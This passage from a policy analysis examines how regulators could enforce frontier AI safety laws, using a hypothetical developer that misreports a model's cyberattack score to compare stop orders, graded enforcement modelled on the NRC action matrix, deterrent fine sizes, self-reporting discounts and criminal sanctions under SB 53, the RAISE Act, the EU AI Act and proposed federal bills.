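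Anthropic's draft bill would make it hardest to stop a model. In June 2026 the company called on Congress to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. Four months later *Politico* published the draft, which Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

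The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, so a state could not step in if the department failed to act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

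The draft's concern about independence is reasonable. Four months earlier the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's own models off the market, so the company has good reason to want a judge involved. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on security and containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act's. But requiring a judge's permission before an emergency order, while it protects the developer from a mistaken order, leaves a dangerous model running until the court decides. A judge could instead review the order within days of its issue.

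In September, Senate negotiators were working on a further draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That draft would also override state AI laws.

### Graded enforcement

Most failures that a compliance report reveals don't call for a stop order. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators arrange their powers as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion. If that fails, it issues a warning, then imposes penalties, and at the narrow top suspends or revokes the company's licence. It moves back down when the company starts to cooperate.

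A company takes a polite request at the base of the pyramid more seriously if it knows the regulator can escalate to the measures at the top. The steps in between matter just as much, because a regulator whose only sanction is closing a company down will rarely use it, and the company knows that. The July FRONTIER Act, at least as its sponsors summarise it, has this weakness, since the Commerce Department could shut down A-5 but could not order A to install a lock. The EU's powers come closest to a full pyramid.

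Graded enforcement also affects what developers write. A volunteered that its control was missing. If the regulator responds by taking A-4 off the market, A will word its next summary more guardedly. If A instead gets 30 days to install the control, and faces a harsher measure only if it doesn't, it has much less to lose by telling the truth.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has turned this idea into a table, which it calls the action matrix. Since 2000 it has assessed each reactor using indicators that the operator reports every quarter and findings from NRC inspectors, some of whom work permanently at the plant. Each indicator and finding gets a colour: green, white, yellow or red.

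One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. For many inspection findings, the colour depends on how much the failing raises the estimated chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million per year is green, and more than one in 10,000 is red.

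The colours together place a plant in one of five columns, each with its own response. The table below simplifies the matrix as it stood in the early 2020s and adds hypothetical equivalents for AI.

| Results at a nuclear plant | NRC response | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspection | All required tests run and no safety correction overdue |
| One or two white | Extra inspection of the cause and the repair | A safety correction up to 30 days late |
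| Three white in one area, or one yellow | Broader inspection, including whether the problem extends further | A required control still missing 30 days after its deadline |
| Several yellow, one red, or a long decline | Inspection of the whole plant, and a formal letter or order on repairs | Weights stolen or control of a model lost while a required control was missing |
| Unacceptable performance overall | Order to change, suspend or revoke the licence; the plant does not run | The developer cannot show that it controls the model |

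The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts shows how the NRC can use the upper steps of the matrix to act forcefully without shutting a reactor down. In September 2015 the NRC moved Pilgrim to the fourth column, one step from a compulsory shutdown. The reactor kept running while inspectors examined the plant and its owner, Entergy, worked through a long list of repairs. The NRC returned Pilgrim to the first column in March 2019, a few months before Entergy closed it for financial reasons.

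The colours in the matrix measure safety performance. The NRC can separately penalise an operator that lies to it or wilfully breaks a rule, even if the lie concerned equipment that was working perfectly. An AI regulator could also treat safety and honesty separately, so that a false report about a harmless test would still have consequences.

The NRC's thresholds would be much harder to copy. The NRC could set them using decades of operating records and engineering models of how a reactor core fails. Nobody has a comparable model for converting seven completed cyberattack tasks into a yearly chance of catastrophe. The first AI thresholds would therefore have to measure mainly whether a developer had kept its promises. They would be easy to apply, because a regulator can count the days since a deadline such as 31 August, but they would reward developers for promising little. A minimum standard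 for frameworks, such as the one the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write, would limit that incentive.

A fixed table can also be too slow for AI. A reactor's design changes little from one quarter to the next, whereas A-5 may gain a new ability in a week. Regulators would need permission to skip steps when a report revealed an immediate danger, as the NRC can by issuing immediate orders.

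### Developer A's missing control

On 30 September 2027, A still has not installed the two-person control, 30 days after its deadline. The regulators learn of this within days of one another, because A also has to explain the causes of the May theft in its final incident report to the EU's AI Office, due on 28 September.

The EU's AI Office would probably open a dialogue with A. A could easily resolve the case by offering to install the control by the end of October and let an outsider test it. The Commission could then make the offer binding and close the case. If A refused, the Commission might have to evaluate A-4 before ordering the control, and A would normally have ten working days to comment on the draft order.

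Withdrawing A-4 from sale would be a poor remedy here, because the weights would stay in A's storage, where somebody could copy them again. The order has to address the security of that storage. If A keeps A-5 there too, the control would protect both models. If it keeps A-5 elsewhere, Article 93 gives the Commission no obvious way to protect it, because A has never put A-5 on the market.

In Sacramento, the Office of Emergency Services could write to A and pass the summary to the attorney general. A has admitted that it didn't follow its own framework, which violates SB 53, so the attorney general could sue for a penalty without proving that any statement was false. The attorney general would need A's agreement or a court order under the Unfair Competition Law to have the control installed. Bonta's office sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face hack. At that pace,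 a suit against A would begin on 26 January 2028. The attorney general could ask for a temporary order sooner, but would have to persuade a judge that the matter was urgent even though the state's own agency had received the news four months earlier.

Now suppose Congress had enacted the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A is big enough to need an outside assessor. The assessor would recommend installing the control, and A would have 14 days to respond. If A did nothing, the government could sue for daily penalties. An emergency order would require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. That finding would be plausible for A-5, which can carry out cyberattacks and whose weights a thief could copy, but much harder to support if only an older, weaker model were at risk.

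The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers the "storage" of a model, but the power to issue emergency orders covers only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could forbid A to use A-5 until it had installed the control, but A could comply by switching A-5 off and leaving the weights where they were. The order would put pressure on A to install the control but would not protect the weights in the meantime. Adding "storage" to the clause on emergency orders would fix this.

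### Objections to stop orders

Regulators make mistakes. If all of A's $20 billion in annual revenue came from A-4, a wrongful 45-day suspension would cost A about $2.5 billion. Hospitals, banks and the engineers who use A-4 to repair security flaws would also lose access to it. Putting expiry dates on orders limits the damage, and keeping the orders narrow limits it more. Court review would help most if it came early, but the July bill delays it until there is a final order. Letting a judge review a provisional order after, for example, ten days would give developers most of the protection in Anthropic's draft without making the government wait before acting.

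Political misuse is a more serious objection because it has a recent example. The administration restricted Anthropic's models while fighting the company in court over a defence contract. The Center for American Progress accepts that the export controls may have been legitimate but argues that nobody can tell, because the government kept its framework secret. It imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other. According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, critics who favour light regulation, similarly warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make companies hold back new models.

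This danger would remain without a statute, because the June 2026 controls needed no new law. The July bill would have made its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive every order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders. These are real improvements, but they have two weaknesses. An official could give a different reason, such as trade policy, and use another law. And because the bill allows restrictions on "particular persons", a Secretary could favour some users over others for up to 45 days under a provisional order that the public might never see. Publishing provisional orders, with technical details removed, would be an easy correction. The Center for American Progress would go further and consider letting Congress override a restriction.

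Some critics also call such restrictions prior restraints, meaning government bans on expression before it happens. American courts rarely allow these. The argument is stronger against an order that keeps a model from the public because of what it might tell people than against one that requires the developer to secure the model's weights.

A rule that covers only released models could also make things worse. If the government blocks the sale of A-5, A can keep using it to write code and start training runs, with fewer outsiders watching. Article 93 and approval requirements that apply only to release share this limitation. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal deployment as well, and the July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict internal use and development. To use that power, the Secretary would need to know what A-5 can do and have to learn most of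 it from A's own reports.

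## Fines for reporting failures: how large and how likely they must be

If a regulator learns what A-5 can do mainly from Developer A's own reports, lying has to cost A more than A gains from it. Under SB 53, California can fine A at most $1 million per violation for a false risk summary. A has $20 billion in annual revenue, so it takes in $1 million every 26 minutes.

### What the laws and bills charge

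| Instrument | Failure | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Missing or non-compliant document, prohibited false statement, unreported incident, or breach of the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same four failures | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| RAISE Act | No current disclosure statement | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid contributions to the office's costs |
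| EU AI Act, Article 101 (in force) | Breach of the duties on general-purpose models; refusing an information request or answering it misleadingly; ignoring an order; refusing access to a model | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | Breach of the reporting, framework or audit duties | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
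| FRONTIER Act | Missing or false disclosure statement | $10,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Breach of an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Non-compliance with the bill | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Non-compliance, or defying a shutdown order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defiance |
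| S. 2938 (bill) | Non-compliance with the bill | At least $1 million a day |

A late amendment to California's SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original maximums were also ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, until the amendment of March 2026 reduced them, as Morrison Foerster notes.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent infringement. In setting the fine, it must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. If the developer appeals, the EU's courts may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

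The July version of the FRONTIER Act would fine any frontier developer that breaks its reporting rules, including the low-revenue start-ups that SB 53 can't fine. But in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the ban on false statements covers only the public transparency report that accompanies a new model. A separate clause covers false statements in the follow-up report that the largest developers send after an outside assessment. Neither provision mentions the confidential quarterly summary, where A lied about A-5. Government lawyers could argue that a false summary isn't the "summary of an assessment" that the bill requires, or turn to general criminal law.

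The other bills have had less attention. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the amounts for the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, Senator Josh Hawley's bill of that number is unusual in setting a minimum fine instead of a maximum, so a sympathetic judge could not reduce the fine to a token sum.

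### What counts as one violation

The size of a "per violation" fine depends on how a court counts violations, and neither state's law sets a rule for counting them. A's false summary could break three rules. It contains a false statement, it is arguably not a compliant document, and it hides A's failure to apply the stronger controls its own framework requires at a score of 5. If a court counted all three, California's maximum would be $3 million. New York's would be $7 million if the second and third violations counted as "subsequent" ones, or $3 million if that word requires an earlier judgment against A.

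It is also unclear whether a continuing failure, such as A filing its September summary 90 days late, counts as one violation or 90. A's lawyers would point out that New York's law sets a daily fine for a missing disclosure statement but not for a missing summary, which suggests that the legislature chose not to fine missing summaries by the day. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that the amount of the fine depends on "the severity of the violation", so a court could fine A more for a long delay, but only up to the maximum.

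Under the FRONTIER Act, a missing report would clearly cost up to $1 million a day, but the penalty for a false report is less clear. Developer A could argue that it broke the law only on the day it published the report, which would limit the fine to $1 million. The government would reply that the violation continues for as long as the false report stays on A's website. After 180 days, the maximum fines under the two readings differ by $179 million. The bill could settle this by stating that a false report remains a violation until the developer corrects it.

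California's attorney general can also seek large penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. It allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson on that basis. If A sent a false safety claim to 200,000 customers, the maximum would be $500 million. Counting this way works badly for a confidential summary, because A sends it to one California agency, not to customers.

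### When a fine deters

In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a bet. Let G be what a company gains by lying, p the probability that it ends up paying a fine, and F the size of that fine. A company that lies keeps G and pays F with probability p, so on average lying earns it:

G − pF

Telling the truth earns it nothing extra. A company that cares only about average profit will therefore tell the truth only if

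pF > G, or equivalently F > G/p.

The expected penalty is pF, the probability of paying the fine multiplied by its size. A fine equal to the gain is enough only if the company is certain to pay it. If the chance of paying is one in four, the fine must be more than four times the gain.

Suppose A now wants to sell A-5. The true score of seven would require A to install stronger controls first, which would delay the release by 30 days. Each day of delay would cost A $5 million in profit, so G is $150 million. Assume also that p is 0.3. That could mean a 50% chance that somebody finds the lie, a 75% chance that the authorities then bring a case, and an 80% chance that they win it. The fine would have to exceed $150 million divided by 0.3, which is $500 million.

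All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how often regulators catch false reports by AI developers. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large American companies are detected. A wrong number in a table of test results could be harder to find than a fraud in audited accounts, and even a false report that is detected may not lead to a fine.

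To compare the rules, assume that A repeats the false score in every document it files about A-5, including the Model Report it must submit to the EU once it sells the model. Also assume that a daily fine runs for 180 days, that every violation counts once, and that each authority imposes its maximum.

| Rule | Fine | Expected penalty if p = 0.3 | Expected penalty if p = 0.2 | Probability needed to deter A |
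|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million | None is high enough |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | None is high enough |
| Schatz-Warner bill | $45 million | $13.5 million | $9 million | None is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | $180 million | $54 million | $36 million | Above 83% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $20 billion | $600 million | $180 million | $120 million | Above 25% |

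Only the EU's fine deters developer A, and only if the probability of being fined is above 25%. At 20%, the expected penalty is $120 million, less than the $150 million that A gains.

California needs a larger fine in SB 53, because developer A would gain $149 million by lying even if the state caught every lie. The EU's maximum fine is large enough, but the AI Office has to check enough reports and win enough cases for developers to believe that p, the chance of being fined for a false report, is above a quarter. Hiring engineers there would deter more false reports than raising the maximum from 3% to 4%, if the extra staff raised p from 0.2 to 0.3. In Illinois, the yearly independent audits that start in 2028 should also raise p, provided the auditors check the logs.

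Who may bring a case also affects p. The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue, so customers and competitors can't sue under it if the attorney general is busy. The FRONTIER Act would let the US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in sue over the same false report, so it is less likely that all of them would ignore it. But once the federal government sued, state suits over the same violations would have to wait, so A would be unlikely to pay several sets of fines for one false report.

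The outside assessors would affect p even more, since they could read the logs. The July bill forbids an assessor from knowingly misrepresenting what it finds, but the penalty clause in that part of the bill covers only developers, so an assessor that covered up for its client could lose its licence but would not be fined.

### Silence, lateness and lies

A regulator notices a missing summary at once, so the probability of a fine could be close to 1 if the authorities routinely sued. The fine would then need to be only a little larger than what the developer gains by not filing. If a developer spends $10 million a year on 17 filings, skipping one saves it about $600,000. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be enough to deter a developer that only wants to save on paperwork.

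A single $1 million fine isn't enough if the summary would have revealed the score of seven. A could file nothing, pay the fine and release A-5 on time. A daily fine deters this much better. At $1 million a day with p close to 1, the fines would cancel A's $150 million gain after 150 days without a filing.

Under California's single maximum, a company that has decided to hide a result also does better by filing a false report than by filing none, although a false report does more harm. If A files nothing, it almost certainly pays $1 million. If it files a false summary, it pays $1 million with probability 0.3, for an expected penalty of $300,000. To remove the advantage of lying, the fine for a false report would have to be at least 3.3 times the fine for a missing one.

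### Delay, orders and honest mistakes

Becker's condition leaves out the time between the lie and the fine. A earns its $150 million now, whereas a contested fine could take years. If A can earn 10% a year on its money, a $600 million fine due in three years costs it $451 million in today's terms. At p = 0.3, the expected penalty falls from $180 million to $135 million, so even the EU's maximum fine no longer deters A. The Commission could offset this by increasing the fine the longer the infringement lasts, but only up to the 3% limit.

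A remedial order, by contrast, lowers the fine needed to deter A. If the regulator always catches A before the release, when it catches A at all, and makes it install the controls, A loses the gain as well as paying the fine. The fine then has to exceed only G(1 − p)/p, or $350 million instead of $500 million. The order helps most if the regulator checks before a release, because a later order cannot undo the 30 days in which customers used a model without its safeguards.

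Regulators also punish honest companies by mistake. If an honest developer faces a probability q of a wrongful fine, its expected fine is qF, and the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q)F > G. With the EU's $600 million fine, p at 0.3 and q at 0.05, the left side is exactly $150 million, which does not exceed G. A regulator that mistook chance differences between test runs for lies would raise q along with p. The states' good-faith exemption lowers q but also gives liars a defence.

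Very large fines for reporting false scores can discourage testing, because a developer can't misreport a score it never measured. If the fine is $600 million for reporting a false score and $1 million for skipping a test, the developer's lawyers may recommend running fewer tests. The fine for skipping a required test therefore has to rise along with the fine for falsifying a score.

### Paying less for owning up

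The size of the fine also affects whether a company that has already lied will confess. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a regulator can get violators to confess by fining them slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. The law then deters almost as much as before.

If the fine is the EU's maximum of $600 million and p is 0.3, staying silent after a lie costs A $180 million on average. If confessing also cost $600 million, A would never confess. If confessing cost nothing, A would lie, release A-5 on time, confess the next day and keep the $150 million. If the Commission instead charged $175 million for a confession, A would confess once it had lied, because $175 million is less than $180 million. But A wouldn't lie in the first place, because even confessing would cost more than the $150 million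 it stood to gain.

Kaplow and Shavell argued for the discount mainly because it saves on enforcement. The regulator doesn't have to investigate companies that confess and can spend its time on the rest. Companies that dislike risk also prefer a certain fine of $175 million to the risk of a $600 million one. For AI, the discount also helps the regulator learn about a dangerous model while it can still do something about it.

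The reduced fine for confessing must be less than pF, the expected fine for staying silent, so with p at 0.3 the regulator has to take more than 70% off the full fine. It must also be more than G to deter the lie, which here leaves a range between $150 million and $180 million. A discount can't make up for a low chance of detection. If p falls to 0.2, the expected fine for staying silent is only $120 million, and no reduced fine can both draw out a confession and deter the lie.

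The US Environmental Protection Agency has used a similar discount since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, revised in 2000, the agency divides a fine into the money a company saved by breaking the rules and a punitive part based on how serious the violation was. A company can avoid the whole punitive part if it finds its own violation through regular audits, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it by a deadline that is usually 60 days, and meets several other conditions. If it found the violation some other way but meets the remaining conditions, the agency reduces the punitive part by 75%. In both cases the agency may still collect what the company saved. Repeat offenders and companies whose violations caused serious actual harm don't qualify.

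A's $600 million would consist of $150 million in gains and $450 million in punishment. With a full discount on the punishment, A would pay $150 million, which is less than the $180 million it expects to lose by staying silent. It would therefore confess, and would end up no better off than if it had told the truth from the start. With a 75% discount, it would pay $262.5 million, so even a discount that large would not get it to confess.

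A company can use the policy only if it discloses a reporting failure within 21 days of discovering it. If an engineer at A finds in August that somebody copied the wrong score into the June summary, A has 21 days from then to disclose it. If A's management knew the score was wrong when it filed the summary, the 21 days began at filing, and disclosing in August would be too late. AI regulators would be sensible to copy this distinction, since they most want companies to look for honest errors.

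SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no discount for self-reporting. But both tie the size of the fine to the severity of the violation, so either state's attorney general could probably publish a policy of seeking smaller fines from developers that correct their own reports. Such a discount would matter little in California, where the maximum fine is only $1 million.

### An incident and its concealment

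The same reasoning applies to incidents. Suppose that a breach of A's framework led to an incident, and that the breach carries a fine B. If A reports the incident, it pays B. If A hides the incident and the regulator finds out, A pays B plus a further fine H for hiding it. Hiding costs p(B + H) on average, so A will report only if

H > B(1 − p)/p.

If the regulator catches 30% of developers that hide an incident, the fine for hiding it must be more than 2.3 times the fine for the underlying breach to deter hiding. The fine must be more than four times as large if the regulator catches 20%, and more than nine times if it catches 10%. Equal fines deter hiding only if the regulator catches more than half.

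California's law sets the same maximum fine for a breach and for hiding it. A developer that reports an incident could pay $1 million for the breach. If it hides the incident and has a 30% chance of being caught, it could pay $2 million if caught, or $600,000 on average. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act also sets one limit for breaching the Act and for misleading the Commission. The limits are backwards in another part of the Act, which covers most other AI companies. National authorities can fine those companies up to 3% of turnover for many breaches but only up to 1% for giving misleading information about them.

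The fine for the breach may be the smallest cost of reporting. Suppose the incident would also cost A $50 million in lost customers and lawsuits once it became known. Adding those costs to the fine makes B effectively $51 million, so H has to exceed $119 million. New liability rules could raise that figure. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable to third parties for unintended actions by their models. That would give A more reason to prevent incidents, but also more reason to hide those it failed to prevent, so a legislature that adopts such a rule should raise the fine for concealment at the same time.

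Keeping incident reports confidential gives developers less to lose by filing them, as does not fining developers for incidents that happened even though they followed an adequate framework. A light fine for every incident, reported or not, would give developers a financial reason to keep quiet.

Daily fines can discourage late reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, hiding an incident would cost up to $1 million for each day after the 72-hour deadline. A developer would have a strong reason to report on the fourth day, but a weak one by the 180th, when coming forward would cost $180 million for certain. If A thought any discovery would come after a year, its expected fine for staying silent would be 0.3 times $365 million, or about $110 million. A developer that missed the deadline through panic or confusion would then have reason never to report. Capping the fine for late reporters well below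 the expected cost of silence would give such a developer a reason to come forward.

### What the formula leaves out

In Becker's model, companies care only about money, but many people obey rules because they are rules, and a fine can weaken that motive. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled and stayed at that level even after they dropped the fine, while it changed little at the four centres without one.

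One explanation is that the parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but came to see the fine as payment for a service. Another is that they learned from the small fine how little the centre would ever do about lateness. Either could apply to A. If the fine is at most $1 million, A's finance department can compare the cost of a false summary with the $150 million.

But the fine in Haifa was tiny, and the experiment does not show that a fine of 1,000 shekels would have failed. Becker's condition also predicts that tiny fines won't deter, though not that they make matters worse. And large companies with legal departments probably already treat fines as costs. A legislature can still make clear that paying a fine doesn't buy permission to lie, by taking away the gain on top of the fine and by fining a second offence much more heavily. New York does the latter by going from $1 million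 to $3 million, but A would hardly notice fines of that size.

Damage to A's reputation adds to the deterrent effect of a fine. If being exposed as a liar would cost A an amount L in lost profit, the condition becomes p(F + L) > G. Under SB 53, L would have to be more than $499 million. If A keeps half of each dollar of sales as profit, it would lose that much by losing 5% of a year's sales, which is possible. Relying on this loss would be risky, because the news might lead some customers to conclude that A-5 is a better model than they had thought. L also depends on the public learning of the lie, so a settlement kept from the public would remove most of it.

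Fines based on turnover are weak against developers with little turnover. Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors and had a turnover of $100 million last year. Three percent of that turnover is $3 million, so the maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million. If a 30-day delay would make the start-up lose its lead over a rival, and $150 million with it, the EU's fine is as poor a deterrent for this company as California's is for A. Fast-growing companies present the same problem, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover while the gain from lying depends on the coming year's sales. A flat daily fine avoids this problem, but a regulator can't collect more than a company owns, so a fine of any size does little to deter a developer close to bankruptcy.

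A developer abroad may own nothing that an American court can seize. If it also has no paying customers in the United States and publishes its weights for anyone to download, the probability that it pays a fine is close to zero. The EU can keep such a company from selling in Europe, but this matters only if the company wants to sell there. Fines therefore work best on developers like A, which have offices, bank accounts and customers in the places that regulate them.

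Even at A, shareholders pay the fine, not the person who approves the false score. An executive who owns 0.1% of A would bear $600,000 of a $600 million fine, or $180,000 on average if p is 0.3. If releasing A-5 on time brings that executive a $2 million bonus, the executive gains on average by lying, even though the company's expected fine of $180 million exceeds its $150 million gain. A's board could demand the bonus back, but it would first have to find out who approved the number, which is harder if nobody signed the summary.

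## Criminal sanctions for false or missing reports

A fine on Developer A has little effect on the executive who approved the false score, while a criminal sanction punishes that executive directly. The company can pay for the defence lawyers, but the executive must serve any sentence personally. But the government has to prove much more in a criminal case than when it sues for a fine.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

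To win a civil penalty in an American court, a government lawyer normally has to show only that the violation probably happened. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a single unpersuaded juror can prevent it.

Most crimes also depend on the defendant's state of mind. Suppose A's chief risk officer signs the June summary, which gives A-5's score as four when the logged score was seven. The officer is negligent if a careful person in that job would have checked the logs, and reckless if they suspected an error and signed anyway. If they had seen the correct score before signing, they acted knowingly. In most federal false-statement cases, they acted wilfully only if they also knew that lying to the regulator was unlawful, but they need not have known which statute prohibited it.

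People who avoid reading the logs may still be treated as knowing what the logs show. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believe it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it.

| Design | What the prosecutor must prove | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| General false-statement law (18 U.S.C. 1001) | A material falsehood or concealment in a federal matter, made knowingly and wilfully | 5 years in most cases |
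| Federal perjury (18 U.S.C. 1621) | A material statement under oath or penalty of perjury that the signer did not believe | 5 years |
| Offence of misleading a regulator (UK Online Safety Act) | A materially false answer to a formal request, given knowingly or recklessly | 2 years |
| Responsible-officer liability (US food and drug law) | A violation by the company, and an officer with the authority to prevent or correct it | 1 year for a first offence |

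Section 1001 covers almost anything people tell the federal government, under oath or not. A statement is material if it could influence an official decision, even if the officials never believed it. A-5's score would easily qualify as material, because A has to apply stronger controls at a score of five.

The same law is harder to use against people who stay silent, because prosecutors can punish concealment only if the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court rejected concealment charges against an official who had not volunteered information to ethics officers, because no rule clearly required him to. A reporting statute that creates a duty to disclose can therefore make concealment a crime, even if the statute creates no offence of its own.

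Perjury no longer requires a sworn oath, because federal and Californian law both accept a signed declaration "under penalty of perjury" instead. The declaration identifies one person who vouched for the report and warns that person of the penalty beforehand, though it doesn't make a lie much easier to prove.

Perjury law also leaves a gap for statements that are true but misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant to mislead. Suppose developer A ran its cyberattack test three times, its model A-5 completed seven, six and four of the ten tasks, and an officer swore that "A-5 completed four of ten tasks". That is true of one run but leaves out the two higher scores. A regulator can close this gap by asking for the score of every run.

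Under responsible-officer liability, an officer can be convicted without proof of intent. In 1971 federal inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to Acme's president, John Park, but inspectors found rodents again on their next visit. Park said he had delegated the problem to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

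The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors needed to show only that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to do either has a defence. Convicted officers can face jail as well as small fines. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company to three months each after a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences.

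A similar rule for AI would suit missing summaries much better than false ones. A regulator can easily establish whether a summary arrived, and a chief executive can make sure that it does. But if the rule were applied to A-5's score, it could convict an officer whom an engineer had deceived.

### Where AI rules stand

| Instrument | Offence for a false or missing report |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | None |
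| RAISE Act (New York) | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | None known |
| EU AI Act | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | None, though wilful breach of an emergency order is a crime |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) and MONITOR Act (bills) | None known |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | None known; sponsors promise civil penalties |

General criminal law fills some of this gap. New York makes it a misdemeanour to file a document with a public office knowing it contains a false statement, and a felony if the filer also intends to defraud the state. In California, knowingly filing a false "instrument" is a felony. In *People v. Powers* (2004), a state appeals court applied that offence to false fishing records.

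Nobody has tested either offence on a risk summary. A's lawyers would argue that a free-form summary is nothing like a deed or a licence application. Prosecutors could reply that A, like the fishing operator, is filing because a statute requires it.

Section 1001 would not normally cover a summary that A sends only to California's government. It probably does cover what A tells the White House task force, because it applies even to voluntary statements if they concern the government's official work. An employee who falsely told the task force that an auditor had started work could face prison, although breaking a sincere promise to hire one is not a lie. The voluntary accord may therefore expose A's staff to a federal charge that SB 53 does not.

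Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, A would send its quarterly summaries to the Commerce Department, so section 1001 would apply to them. That matters because the bill's own ban on false statements may not cover the lie about A-5. Section 1001 would also apply to outside assessors, who face no fines under the bill, if they lied in their reports to the department.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives creates one crime of its own. Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or wilfully directs or induces a violation, could receive up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This covers an executive who tells engineers to keep running A-5. Violating an order would also be easier to prove than lying, because the order has to describe the restrictions and takes effect when the government serves it on the company.

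This offence covers provisional orders as well as final ones, so an executive could risk prison for disobeying an order that no judge had reviewed. The bill also stops courts from re-examining a final order's validity in an enforcement action, which might include a criminal trial. Congress could limit the crime to final orders.

The three newer proposals appear to rely on civil enforcement. Hashim and colleagues mention no reporting offence in any of them, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes "civil penalties for violations" of the SAFE AI Act. The European Commission can fine companies but cannot prosecute anyone. No prosecutor appears to have charged a frontier developer or its staff over a safety report.

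### The perjury clause in SB 1047

California came closest to a criminal rule in 2024. The April version of SB 1047, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly certification of the developer's compliance under penalty of perjury.

The certificate had to describe the hazardous capabilities that a model had or might reasonably have, the results of capability tests, and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would be insufficient. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, but it also had to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury. The bill applied California's existing perjury law, which carries up to four years in prison, to these documents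 and did not create a new crime.

Opponents of the bill, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their models. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, not an honest mistake.

Wiener was right about perjury, since California's standard jury instructions tell jurors to acquit a defendant who actually believed the statement, even if the belief was mistaken. But his reply did not address a weakness in the clause. The officer had to certify compliance with a whole section of the law, including duties to take "reasonably necessary" measures and not to start training if an "unreasonable risk" remained. Those duties depend on judgements about which experts disagree.

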